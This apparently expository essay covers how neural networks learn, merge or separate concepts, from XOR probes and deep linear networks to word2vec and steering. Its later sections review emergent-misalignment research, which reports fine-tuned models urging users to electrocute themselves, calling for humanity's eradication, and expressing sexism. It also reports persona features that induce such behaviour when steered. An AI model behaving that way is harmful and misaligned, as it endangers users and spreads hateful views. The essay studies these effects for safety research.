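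Many parts of a transformer create such interactions. Attention heads have a fixed total of attention to divide, so a head that brings in information about b may bring in less about a. Normalisation alone is also enough. If the vector (1, a, b), with a and b each 0 or 1, is scaled to length one, a probe with weights 1, 0.35 and 0.35 gives 1.00 for "neither", 0.95 for "only a" and for "only b", and 0.98 for "both". A threshold of 0.97 then separates the two XOR cases from the other two, although the network has only rescaled its vectors.

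The margin in that example is small, and a by-product should generally be faint. Marks's results fit this, since "not" was visible in the first principal component of the activations and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. Another researcher passed artificial data through small networks with random weights and found that XORs could become readable when the input features were redundant enough. A later analysis of a toy network found that learning a different combination, such as "a and b", can also make XOR readable.

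Marks tested a version of the by-product explanation in which XORs arise purely by chance. He shuffled Llama's weights, repeated the probes, and concluded that chance was not enough to explain the XORs. Critics replied that a shuffled network is a poor comparison because it doesn't compute a and b well. This reply seems right. The experiment makes it unlikely that just any large network would show these XORs, but a trained network could still produce them as a by-product of computing useful features.

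Other tests suggest that readable XORs are not universal. In an attempted replication with product reviews, probes read the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. In Pythia-70M, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. A linear probe can reach 75% without a third coordinate for the XOR, so both results give little evidence of one. Marks's short, uniform statements may have made a faint signal unusually easy to detect.

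Hermann and Lampinen had already found that when their small networks did not rely on the hard clue, which was a combination of input units, probes could not reliably recover it, though they could still recover single input units with about 80% accuracy. But that clue depended on the input in a more complicated way than the XOR of two prominent features does, and the networks were far smaller than Llama.

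The number of XORs that linear probes can read from a model is also limited. With N features, there are about 2^N ways to choose a group of them and take its XOR. A mathematical result on separating such patterns implies that a space needs at least 2^(N/2) coordinates for linear probes to read all of these XORs. With 5,120 coordinates, that allows at most 24 features, and a language model represents far more. Most of the XORs must therefore be unreadable, whatever their origin.

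XORs could keep probes from generalizing. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth only on statements by Alice. On those statements, the XOR of truth and "the speaker is Bob" matches truth, so a difference-of-means probe would combine both directions. On Bob's statements, the XOR is the opposite of truth. Let the truth direction have strength 1 and the XOR direction strength s, with the two at right angles. Along the probe's direction, the gap between true and false statements is then proportional to 1 + s² for Alice but 1 − s² for Bob. At s = 1, the probe fails completely on Bob's statements. At s = 0.3, 1 − s² is still 0.91.

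Marks found that a probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, so the XOR was probably only weakly represented. A probe trained on statements without "not" worked less well on negated ones. In that case, the relevant XOR is whether the city is in the named country, which we would expect the model to represent strongly.

These results suggest that the XOR of a pair such as "Alice" and "not" is a by-product, and that some other XORs are useful. But the evidence comes almost entirely from probes. A better test would be to erase the XOR direction while keeping the directions for a and b, and see whether predictions on varied text get worse.

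### When ignored distinctions disappear

Whether training erases a distinction seems to depend partly on how the distinction enters the network. If two words have exactly the same role, the network can merge them by changing only their vectors. Images of airplanes and dogs pass through filters that the network also uses for other images, so removing the difference between them would take extra computation or changes to filters that are useful elsewhere. The same is true of a tone of voice or a dialect, which a language model recognises from many words it also uses for other purposes.

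Erasure is most likely near the output, after many passes through the same data, and when normalisation or weight decay discourages unused variation. Most large language models are trained with normalisation and often weight decay, but with few repeated passes. Distinctions that their training ignores are therefore more likely to be weakened than completely erased, unless they were faint to begin with, like the difference between crabs and lobsters in the image network.

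A network trained on coarse labels that group airplanes with dogs may still separate the two because they look different. If so, networks trained from other seeds should separate them too, because they receive the same input. A gap between two interchangeable words that is left over from their random starting vectors should instead vary from seed to seed. One could test this by training several networks on the same coarse labels, fitting a rotation between them using only images with other labels, and checking whether the gap between airplanes and dogs is in a matching place.

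## The order in which distinctions are learned

A network can also fail to distinguish two things because it has not yet trained for long enough. Its random initial weights contain no information about the data, so it must learn even the distinctions that training forces, and it doesn't learn them all at once. In the simplest networks, one can calculate the order exactly.

### Progressive differentiation

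Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. One matrix of weights, W₁, turns the input into a hidden vector, and a second, W₂, turns the hidden vector into predictions. Because this *deep linear network* has no nonlinear step, it can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently.

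Take four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition splits this table into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its *singular value* s measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here, we can find the singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. The pattern that treats all four items alike therefore scores 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern that contrasts animals with plants scores 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns that contrast canary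 with salmon and oak with rose each score 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these scores: √7, √3, 1 and 1.

Let a be the strength of a mode in the network's predictions. It grows at the rate

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little is left to learn. Starting from a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

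a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀ )

Rising from a tiny value ε to within ε of s takes a time of (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode with twice the singular value takes a little over half as long. With a₀ at one millionth and τ at 1, the example gives:

| Mode | Singular value | Time to reach half strength | Share learned at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.8 | 100% |
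| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 4.1 | 95% |
| Canary–salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 2% |
| Oak–rose | 1 | 6.9 | 2% |

If training stops at t = 5, the canary's hidden vector is 1.29 from the oak's but only 0.21 from the salmon's, compared with 1.65 and 1.41 at the end of training. At t = 5, the network has separated animals from plants but has barely separated the canary from the salmon, even though the two clearly differ in the training data.

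The network's predictions show the same confusion. At t = 5, it gives "flies" a value of 0.50 for the canary and 0.48 for the salmon. The first mode contributes 0.25 to the salmon's value because one item in four flies, and the second adds almost as much because one animal in two does. The third mode later removes both contributions. Saxe and colleagues compare this temporary error to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. A network with a single matrix never makes this error, because it learns all its modes at the same relative pace.

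The exact solution assumes a squared-error loss, small initial weights, uncorrelated inputs, and a learning rate low enough for the weights to follow averages over many examples rather than single examples. It determines the hidden vectors only up to a rotation, which is consistent with the need to fit a rotation when comparing separate training runs.

The equations also describe an unforced distinction. Suppose a finch has exactly the same properties as the canary. If δ is the difference between their hidden vectors, then

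τ dδ/dt = −W₂ᵀW₂ δ

Training shrinks only the part of δ that W₂ passes to the output. With seven properties, W₂ can pass on at most seven dimensions at a time, so in a network with 100 hidden units most of the initial gap remains. This remaining part stays about as small as it was at initialization, and its direction depends on the random seed.

Some real categories are too faint for the network to find at all. Suppose K items out of N share F features out of M, and each of those features is present with probability p inside the category and q everywhere else. Saxe and colleagues define the category's *coherence* as

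C = [ (p − q)² / q(1 − q) ] × KF / √(NM)

The network doesn't learn a category whose coherence is 1 or less. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and the term in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 items and 30 features, the coherence falls to 0.71, which is too low.

In this theory, the network learns broad distinctions first only when they have the larger singular values. Broad distinctions do have larger singular values in data from a branching process like evolution, where close relatives share more features. But if the middle-level categories differ sharply enough from one another, as birds might from fish, their singular values can be the largest, and the network then learns them before the broader ones.

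### Learning from word counts

Ordinary text contains no table of items and properties, but it does contain counts of which words occur near each other. The embedding method word2vec (2013) learns from these counts. It raises the dot product between the vectors of words that occur together and lowers it for random pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and weighted the word pairs so that common words would not dominate. Training then fits the dot products to the table

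M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [ ½ (P_ij + P_i P_j) ]

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. A pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has an entry of 1, an unrelated pair 0, and a pair that never occurs together −2.

The eigenvectors of M are patterns across the vocabulary, and they correspond to Saxe's modes. The variance of the embeddings along each eigenvector rises along an S-shaped curve to the eigenvalue λ, over a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/v), where v is the initial variance. The model therefore learns one direction at a time, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue.

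Both versions were trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the standard word2vec model closely followed the predicted course. Its first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the nearest words no longer had an obvious theme. Factorising M directly, without training, gave vectors that solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. The same procedure applied to pointwise mutual information solved only 8.4%, because that measure goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, and capacity is wasted on fitting those pairs.

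These early directions are topics, and the model builds a contrast such as kind–cruel by combining several of them. A few directions supplied most of the average difference vector between verb forms such as "went" and "going", and many of those directions concerned history or change over time. As the model added directions, the average difference at first became stronger relative to the variation among individual pairs. Later directions added more noise than signal, and the pairs became less parallel. More training can therefore make a semantic dimension less regular by the pair test. Analogy scores often stayed high anyway, because the words had also moved farther apart and fewer wrong answers lay near the right one.

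In this theory, a fully trained model with few coordinates is equivalent to a larger one stopped early. Both have only the strongest directions, so they merge the same words.

The circle of months found in language models fits the same account. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. It proves that if this distance is all that matters, the embeddings consist of waves around the calendar. The first wave, with one cycle per year, forms the circle, and faster waves add ripples. If the association between months falls to about 37% over three months, the paper's formula gives the first wave about three times the variance of the second. Given the learning times above, a word2vec-like model should then take about three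 times as long to learn the second wave, so it would distinguish seasons before it could separate neighbouring months well.

The circle persisted even after the team removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words also vary with the time of year. "Snow", for instance, can connect December to January even when the two never share a sentence. A semantic dimension can therefore depend on the statistics of many words besides the ones researchers use to measure it.

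### What carries over to transformers

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends Saxe's result to models that predict the next word. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry records whether the word ever follows the context, minus the column's average. For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest mode separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. The paper shows that a model learns the stronger modes faster.

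The result assumes that each context's hidden vector can take any value, a simplification that Yang and colleagues criticised in proofs of neural collapse. The learning times also come from a squared-error loss, not the loss used in practice. The table records which words can follow a context, but not how likely they are. If "kind" and "cruel" can both follow two contexts, the contexts may have identical columns even when "kind" is much more likely than "cruel" in one of them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use this table because it describes models trained almost without limit on the same data, but that description fits large language models poorly.

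A looser version of the theory has better support. Karkada and colleagues' 2026 paper cites three studies in which language models learned relations between pairs of tokens before relations among larger groups. The circles and curves predicted in the paper also matched the internal representations of a large language model. A transformer may therefore begin with something like word2vec's geometry and build on it. If so, contrasts that are visible in vocabulary should appear before contrasts that are less visible there, such as honesty.

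Different models may learn distinctions in different orders. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that an older, recurrent language model learned parts of speech before topics, whereas word2vec begins with topics. This is probably because the two are trained on different tasks. Word2vec predicts which words appear nearby, and the topic is the best clue to those. The recurrent model predicts the next word, and for that it often matters more whether a noun or a verb is due.

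### Following the loss gradients

Probes show when a distinction becomes readable, but not when the loss is sensitive to it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured this with a score they call *Concept Energy*. At each layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe for a concept and took the k directions that it used. They then computed the gradient g of the next-token loss, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each coordinate of the activation. The share of the squared gradient that falls within the concept's directions is

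π = Σ |Uᵀg|² / Σ |g|²

where the columns of U are the k directions, made perpendicular and of length one. A random set of k directions in a space with d coordinates would capture k/d on average, so the team computed

E = log₂ [ π / (k/d) ]

and subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels:

Concept Energy = E_real − E_random

For example, 15 directions out of 1,000 capture 1.5% of the squared gradient by chance. If the real probe's directions capture 6%, its E is 2. If the random-label probe's directions capture 3%, its E is 1, and the Concept Energy is 1.

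The study covered 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Five of the concepts were statistics of word frequency and word sequences, four were grammatical, and three concerned meaning (types of named entity, noun senses and verb senses). None was a contrast between opposites, such as kind and cruel.

For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. Most of the exceptions were ties, and only part of speech in the larger model had the opposite order.

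The deep linear network gives a reason to expect this order. Its squared gradient along a mode is proportional to a(s − a)², which is largest when the network has learned a third of the mode. The mode's strength grows fastest later, when the network has learned half of it. The interval between these points is short, about 0.35 out of 6.9 units of time for canary–salmon in the example. Wang and colleagues counted a peak as earlier only if the two training steps differed by a factor of more than about 1.4, so the linear theory predicts the order they found but not leads of that size.

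The result also depends on which peak one counts:

| Event in Concept Energy | 410M: earlier / same / later | 1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The evidence therefore suggests that models have an early burst of sensitivity to most concepts, but it does not support the claim that most of this sensitivity comes before the concept is readable.

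About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some peaks came long after probe scores had levelled off. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concept may need continual reinforcement, or that the model may learn it in several episodes. A less interesting possibility is that the extra peaks come from how Concept Energy is calculated. It squares the gradients, so equal pushes towards opposite poles both count, even though they cancel when the weights are updated. A late peak therefore shows that predictions are sensitive to those directions, but doesn't establish that the model is learning the concept again. Concept Energy is also a share, so it can rise because gradients elsewhere have shrunk.

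Probes can detect a concept before it affects the model's behaviour. In the smaller model, probes for whether the coming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, and Concept Energy first peaked around step 360. The model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones rose fastest later, around step 1,400.

### Harmfulness directions during training

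Researchers tracked contrasts closer to kind–cruel in Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 39 checkpoints from the random initial weights to the finished assistant. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, including violence, hate speech and privacy violation, they built a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless requests. They tested how well each direction ranked new harmful requests above harmless ones.

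The directions scored close to the maximum even before training. An untrained model can't understand violence, but its random token vectors are enough to separate texts that use different words. After a language model rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, scores at early checkpoints fell for some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.5 is chance). Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so some other superficial clue remained.

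Matching the requests more closely lowered the early scores further. When each harmless request was a harmful one with only the offending content replaced, the untrained model scored near chance and scores rose more steadily with training. Paraphrasing the harmless requests changed their sentence structure and brought back the high early scores. Scores for a truth direction, tested on statements about cities, also did not start near the maximum. The researchers suspect that this dataset offered fewer shortcuts.

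The geometry shows little sign of progressive differentiation. The similarity between each category and harmfulness in general changed sharply over roughly the first thousand steps, then stayed fairly stable for the rest of pretraining. Privacy was the furthest from the other categories throughout. The average activations for harmful and harmless requests moved at the same times. Much of the change therefore involved the whole space rather than harmfulness in particular.

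Some of the similarity between categories, which was already visible before training, may also come from how the directions were computed. Each direction was the average for a harmful category minus an average of similar harmless requests. If two harmful averages and one harmless average have equal length and are all perpendicular, subtracting the harmless average from each harmful one gives two directions with a cosine of 0.5.

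Steering gave a later date. The team added directions from six checkpoints to the finished assistant and measured how often it refused requests. The earliest directions made its answers incoherent or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably, and directions from after pretraining had a much stronger effect. The model may still have had a usable representation of harm before step 100,000. Its coordinates shifted during training, so an early direction could have worked in its own checkpoint but pointed the wrong way in the finished model. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction, or first rotating the early directions to match the finished model's coordinates, would show whether the model had not yet learned the concept or had learned it in different coordinates.

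## Where models treat different concepts as one

A partly trained network can confuse a canary with a salmon because it hasn't yet learned how they differ. Even a fully trained language model may fail to separate two concepts that nearly always occur together in its training text. If it also fails to separate them in cases where only one applies, the concepts are *joined*, not merely correlated.

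### The cases that disagree

To test for joined concepts, a researcher needs examples of all four combinations:

| | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind** | A nurse who whispers comfort | A coach who shouts a tired runner home |
| **Cruel** | A poisoner with a gentle voice | A guard who beats prisoners |

Either property alone is enough to tell the nurse from the guard, so the test depends on the coach and the poisoner. Suppose kindness adds a vector k to the model's activation and softness adds a vector s, both of length one and with cosine c. The nurse is then at k + s, the coach at k, the poisoner at s and the guard at zero. The distances are

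nurse to guard: √(2 + 2c)  coach to poisoner: √(2 − 2c)

At c = 0.6, the coach and the poisoner are 0.89 apart, which is half the distance between the nurse and the guard. A probe can still separate them if the noise is small, and they coincide only at c = 1.

If k and s are parallel but k is twice as long, the four cases lie on a line at 3, 2, 1 and 0. A probe can then separate the coach from the poisoner, but no single threshold separates the two soft cases, at 3 and 1, from the other two, at 2 and 0. The test should therefore check that probes can classify all four cases correctly on each property.

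The model's answers need a separate check, because later layers may confuse properties that its activations keep apart. If a model treats "Is this person kind?" and "Is this person soft?" as the same question, it gives the same answer to both. One answer must be wrong for the coach, who has only one of the two traits. Across cases where the correct answers differ, the model's accuracy averaged over both questions is therefore exactly 50%.

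Distances between groups can't replace probes, because a probe may separate groups that look almost identical by distance. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, represents 100 hateful tweets and 100 others. By cosine distance, tweets from different groups were only 1.012 times as far apart as tweets from the same group. For sentences about computer science and sentences about Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the distinction between hateful and other speech collapses. But if tweets vary equally along 1,000 dimensions, a ratio of 1.012 means the groups' centres are nearly five standard deviations apart, and a probe with enough examples could separate them almost perfectly.

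### Validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built all four combinations from syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the facts. They call a conclusion *plausible* if it is true in the real world. The percentages show how often Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, judged validity correctly when it had to answer at once:

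| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines and all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines: 100% | All canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats: 61% |
| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines: 68% | All dogs are labradors and some labradors are not canines, so no dogs are canines: 98% |

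The model averaged 99% on cases where validity and plausibility agree and 64% on cases where they disagree. A model that only checked the conclusion against the facts would score 0% on the disagreeing cases. The gap of 0.348 is called the *content effect*. Across ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.42. When the models reasoned step by step, it fell to between −0.01 and 0.15. So plausibility biases the models' judgements of validity, but their answers still distinguish the two concepts.

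To compare the representations, the team built two difference-of-means directions from activations at the last token before the answer. The validity direction came from the syllogisms, and the plausibility direction came from a separate task in which the model judged 1,056 bare conclusions true or false. In layers where steering flipped more than 75% of answers, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in two models. Directions for harmlessness and for whether one word is a broader category than another had cosines of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

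Part of this overlap may come from how the team grouped the examples. They used the model's own answers, not the correct ones, so the bias in the answers carries over into the direction. Suppose validity and plausibility shift the activation by perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the four cases are equally common. Given the accuracies in the table, the share of truly valid arguments is 0.63 higher among those the model judged valid than among those it judged invalid. The share of plausible conclusions is 0.35 higher. The cosine between the measured validity direction and plausibility would then be

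0.35 / √(0.63² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.48

even though the model represents the two independently. This can't be the whole explanation, because with step-by-step reasoning the same calculation gives only about 0.11, yet the measured cosines stayed just as high.

A shared direction for affirmative answers is harder to rule out. Just before a model writes "valid" or "true", its late layers must already make that word likely, and both words are affirmative. The steering results fit this explanation, since the vectors flipped almost every answer when applied in late layers and almost none when applied in early ones. The control tasks don't exclude it, because "hypernym" is not an affirmative answer. A test could have the model answer with arbitrary letters and swap their meanings on half the questions.

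Steering with one concept's vector also changed judgements about the other concept. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where the plausibility vector flipped over 75% of validity judgements, or the validity vector flipped over 75% of truth judgements. A shared answer direction would also produce this result. The cosines did predict behaviour to some extent. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in cosine, after controlling for whether the model reasoned step by step.

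Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two concepts. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. At the best layer, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the errors were spread more evenly but were almost as frequent. If that accuracy is still the average of the four cells, the model went from 64% to about 79% on cases where validity and plausibility disagree, and from 99% to about 86% on cases where they agree. For Qwen3-14B, the team reports a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is identical to one they give for step-by-step reasoning, so it may be a copying error.

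### Narrow training, broad misalignment

More worryingly, models may treat different kinds of bad behaviour as one. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training the finished model further on a small dataset of insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

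In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 ICLR paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on topics such as medicine, finance and extreme sports, and give each question a correct answer and a subtly harmful or incorrect one. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the bad answers, then asked each model eight open-ended questions. Every model became broadly misaligned. The models' answers included extreme sexism and claims that AI is superior to people.

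A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Researchers then tried to limit the bad advice to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when they added enough good examples to prevent this, fewer than 5% of its medical answers contained bad advice.

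What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

total loss = loss on bad medical answers + λ × KL(original model, fine-tuned model)

The team computed the KL divergence on questions from other domains. With a large enough weight λ on this term, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models seemed misaligned only on medical questions until the team scaled up the learned change, which brought the broad misalignment back.

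They compared general and narrow solutions in three forms: a steering vector added at one layer, and two sizes of *LoRA adapter*, a small trainable addition to a model's frozen weights. The general solution was more *efficient*, reaching a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the model. It was also more *stable*. To measure stability, the team replaced the learned change x with

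x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is random noise of the same length, at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 0.8 of the original change and adds 0.6 of noise, so the length stays the same. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When the team removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow models went back to the general solution.

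### The cost of a condition

Training with the penalty produced a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves well elsewhere. The model can therefore represent the distinction between the two, and does not have just a single, undivided concept of bad behaviour. This does not explain why fine-tuning without the penalty tends to ignore the distinction.

A rival explanation needs no joined concepts. "Give bad answers" is a simpler rule than "give bad answers if the question is medical", because a model following the second rule must also recognise medical questions. Is pain in the jaw medical or dental? Suppose both rules give the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when they apply, but the conditional rule misses one medical question in 50 and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01 there. The losses are

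unconditional: −ln 0.9 = 0.105

conditional: 0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.195

Rare failures nearly double the loss. The unconditional rule incurs no offsetting loss, because the fine-tuning data contain only medical questions. Training on this dataset therefore does not force the model to keep its good behaviour on other questions distinct, even if the original model represents that distinction clearly.

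This explains why bad advice might spread to finance, but not why the model also praises male dominance. A model following an unconditional rule could give subtly wrong answers to everything without doing that. To praise male dominance as well, the model must already associate bad advice with such views. The mixing experiment also counts against the rival view, because training on good advice in other domains directly penalises the unconditional rule. However, the general questions may have resembled neither the good examples nor the bad ones.

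The loss comparison also has a weakness, because the narrow models had to satisfy an extra penalty and would be expected to fit the medical data somewhat worse however they represented the concepts. A useful control would train a model to answer medical questions in rhyme. If "always rhyme" beats "rhyme if medical" by a similar margin, the added difficulty of meeting the condition explains most of the preference, since medicine and rhyme are clearly separate concepts.

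### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues also found that misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets had cosines above 0.8, and that removing one such direction realigned models trained on other datasets. This is the best evidence for a common representation of bad behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, replicated the high cosines for datasets in similar formats, but not for code:

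| Datasets behind the two directions | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice, the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice, insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice, insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
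| Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes rewritten as code | Qwen2.5 32B | −0.12 |

Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, so the low figures do not necessarily come from different kinds of badness. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a difference of means between good and bad answers may also pick up their content and style.

The results of one ablation experiment are harder to explain by format. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The second direction must have included something that limited the medical model's misalignment. However, this is a single pair of models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how fragile such results can be. In its early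 experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this apparent effect was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply turns up one general trait. They measured how far each test prompt's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts. The farther away the prompt, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models merely instructed to act evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness.

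Comparisons of other models also found several misalignment directions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that its misalignment vectors are specific to each domain, with no single vector for "evilness". Another researcher compared vectors from six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors from two versions that different groups trained on bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.85 with each other, but about −0.2 with the vector from a version trained on helpful answers full of profanity. Noise is unlikely to explain the low values, because the two medical vectors agree so closely. But profanity isn't obviously a kind of misalignment, so one would expect it to have its own direction.

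Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to find several "misaligned persona" features in OpenAI's models. A toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models. For each model, they selected about 30 features that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, then steered with them one at a time. About a fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned. Steering with the strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time.

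The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B had different effects on the same prompt. One produced fantasies of being worshipped, another rules about how men and women should behave, and the third calls for mass action. Random features from the same pool almost never had such effects. Some features that strongly induced misalignment failed to remove it when the team steered them in the opposite direction, so fine-tuning does not necessarily act through the feature with the strongest steering effect.

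The behaviour of fine-tuned models also suggests that misalignment is more than one trait. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. These differences, together with the high cosines between some misalignment directions, suggest that the kinds of misalignment are separable but have something in common, much as human ratings on different scales share a factor of good and bad.

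Fine-tuning may also bring concepts closer together. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3-235B's activations under different persona prompts spanned fewer effective dimensions after misaligned training than after harmless training. A test for merged concepts should therefore use the original model, since fine-tuning may itself merge them.

### Coverage and interference

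If concepts become bundled because a model rarely sees them apart, training on more combinations should separate them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search* using SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". They trained small transformers on 4% to 80% of the possible commands, always with 100,000 training examples, so that only the variety changed. When the models saw few of the possible commands, their representations clustered by role, with actions in one group and modifiers in another. The representations spread out more evenly in all directions when the models saw more of the commands.

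Small angles between concepts' directions can cause errors through *interference*. Suppose a later layer detects "jump" whenever the dot product of the activation with the "jump" direction is above 0.5. If another concept's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it, that concept alone gives a dot product of 0.6 and triggers a false detection, which it wouldn't at a cosine of 0.1. In principle, a network can decode overlapping directions perfectly when few are active at once, but noise makes this harder as the directions get closer.

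The team scored the *compositional interference* of a command from the cosines between its concepts. For each concept, they added up the absolute cosines with the others and divided by the number of concepts in the command. The score is the largest result. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.6 give a score of 0.3. If a command has three concepts, with cosines of 0.6 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C, then A gives the largest result, and the score is (0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.27.

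Commands with higher scores produced more errors in every model whose accuracy was between 20% and 99%. The team reports that neither command length nor how often the concepts occurred together explained the result. A similar score also predicted failures in large language models. The team tested two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, only when the model could answer each step separately. After they grouped the questions by interference, accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of −0.86 with the score.

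Lu and colleagues also compared the activation for a fact stated in English with the main directions of text in another language. Models failed to recall the fact in that language more often when the overlap was greater. The overlap score beat the baseline in every language for two Llama models, and in every language except Chinese for Qwen2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may represent facts directly in Chinese because it was trained heavily on both English and Chinese.

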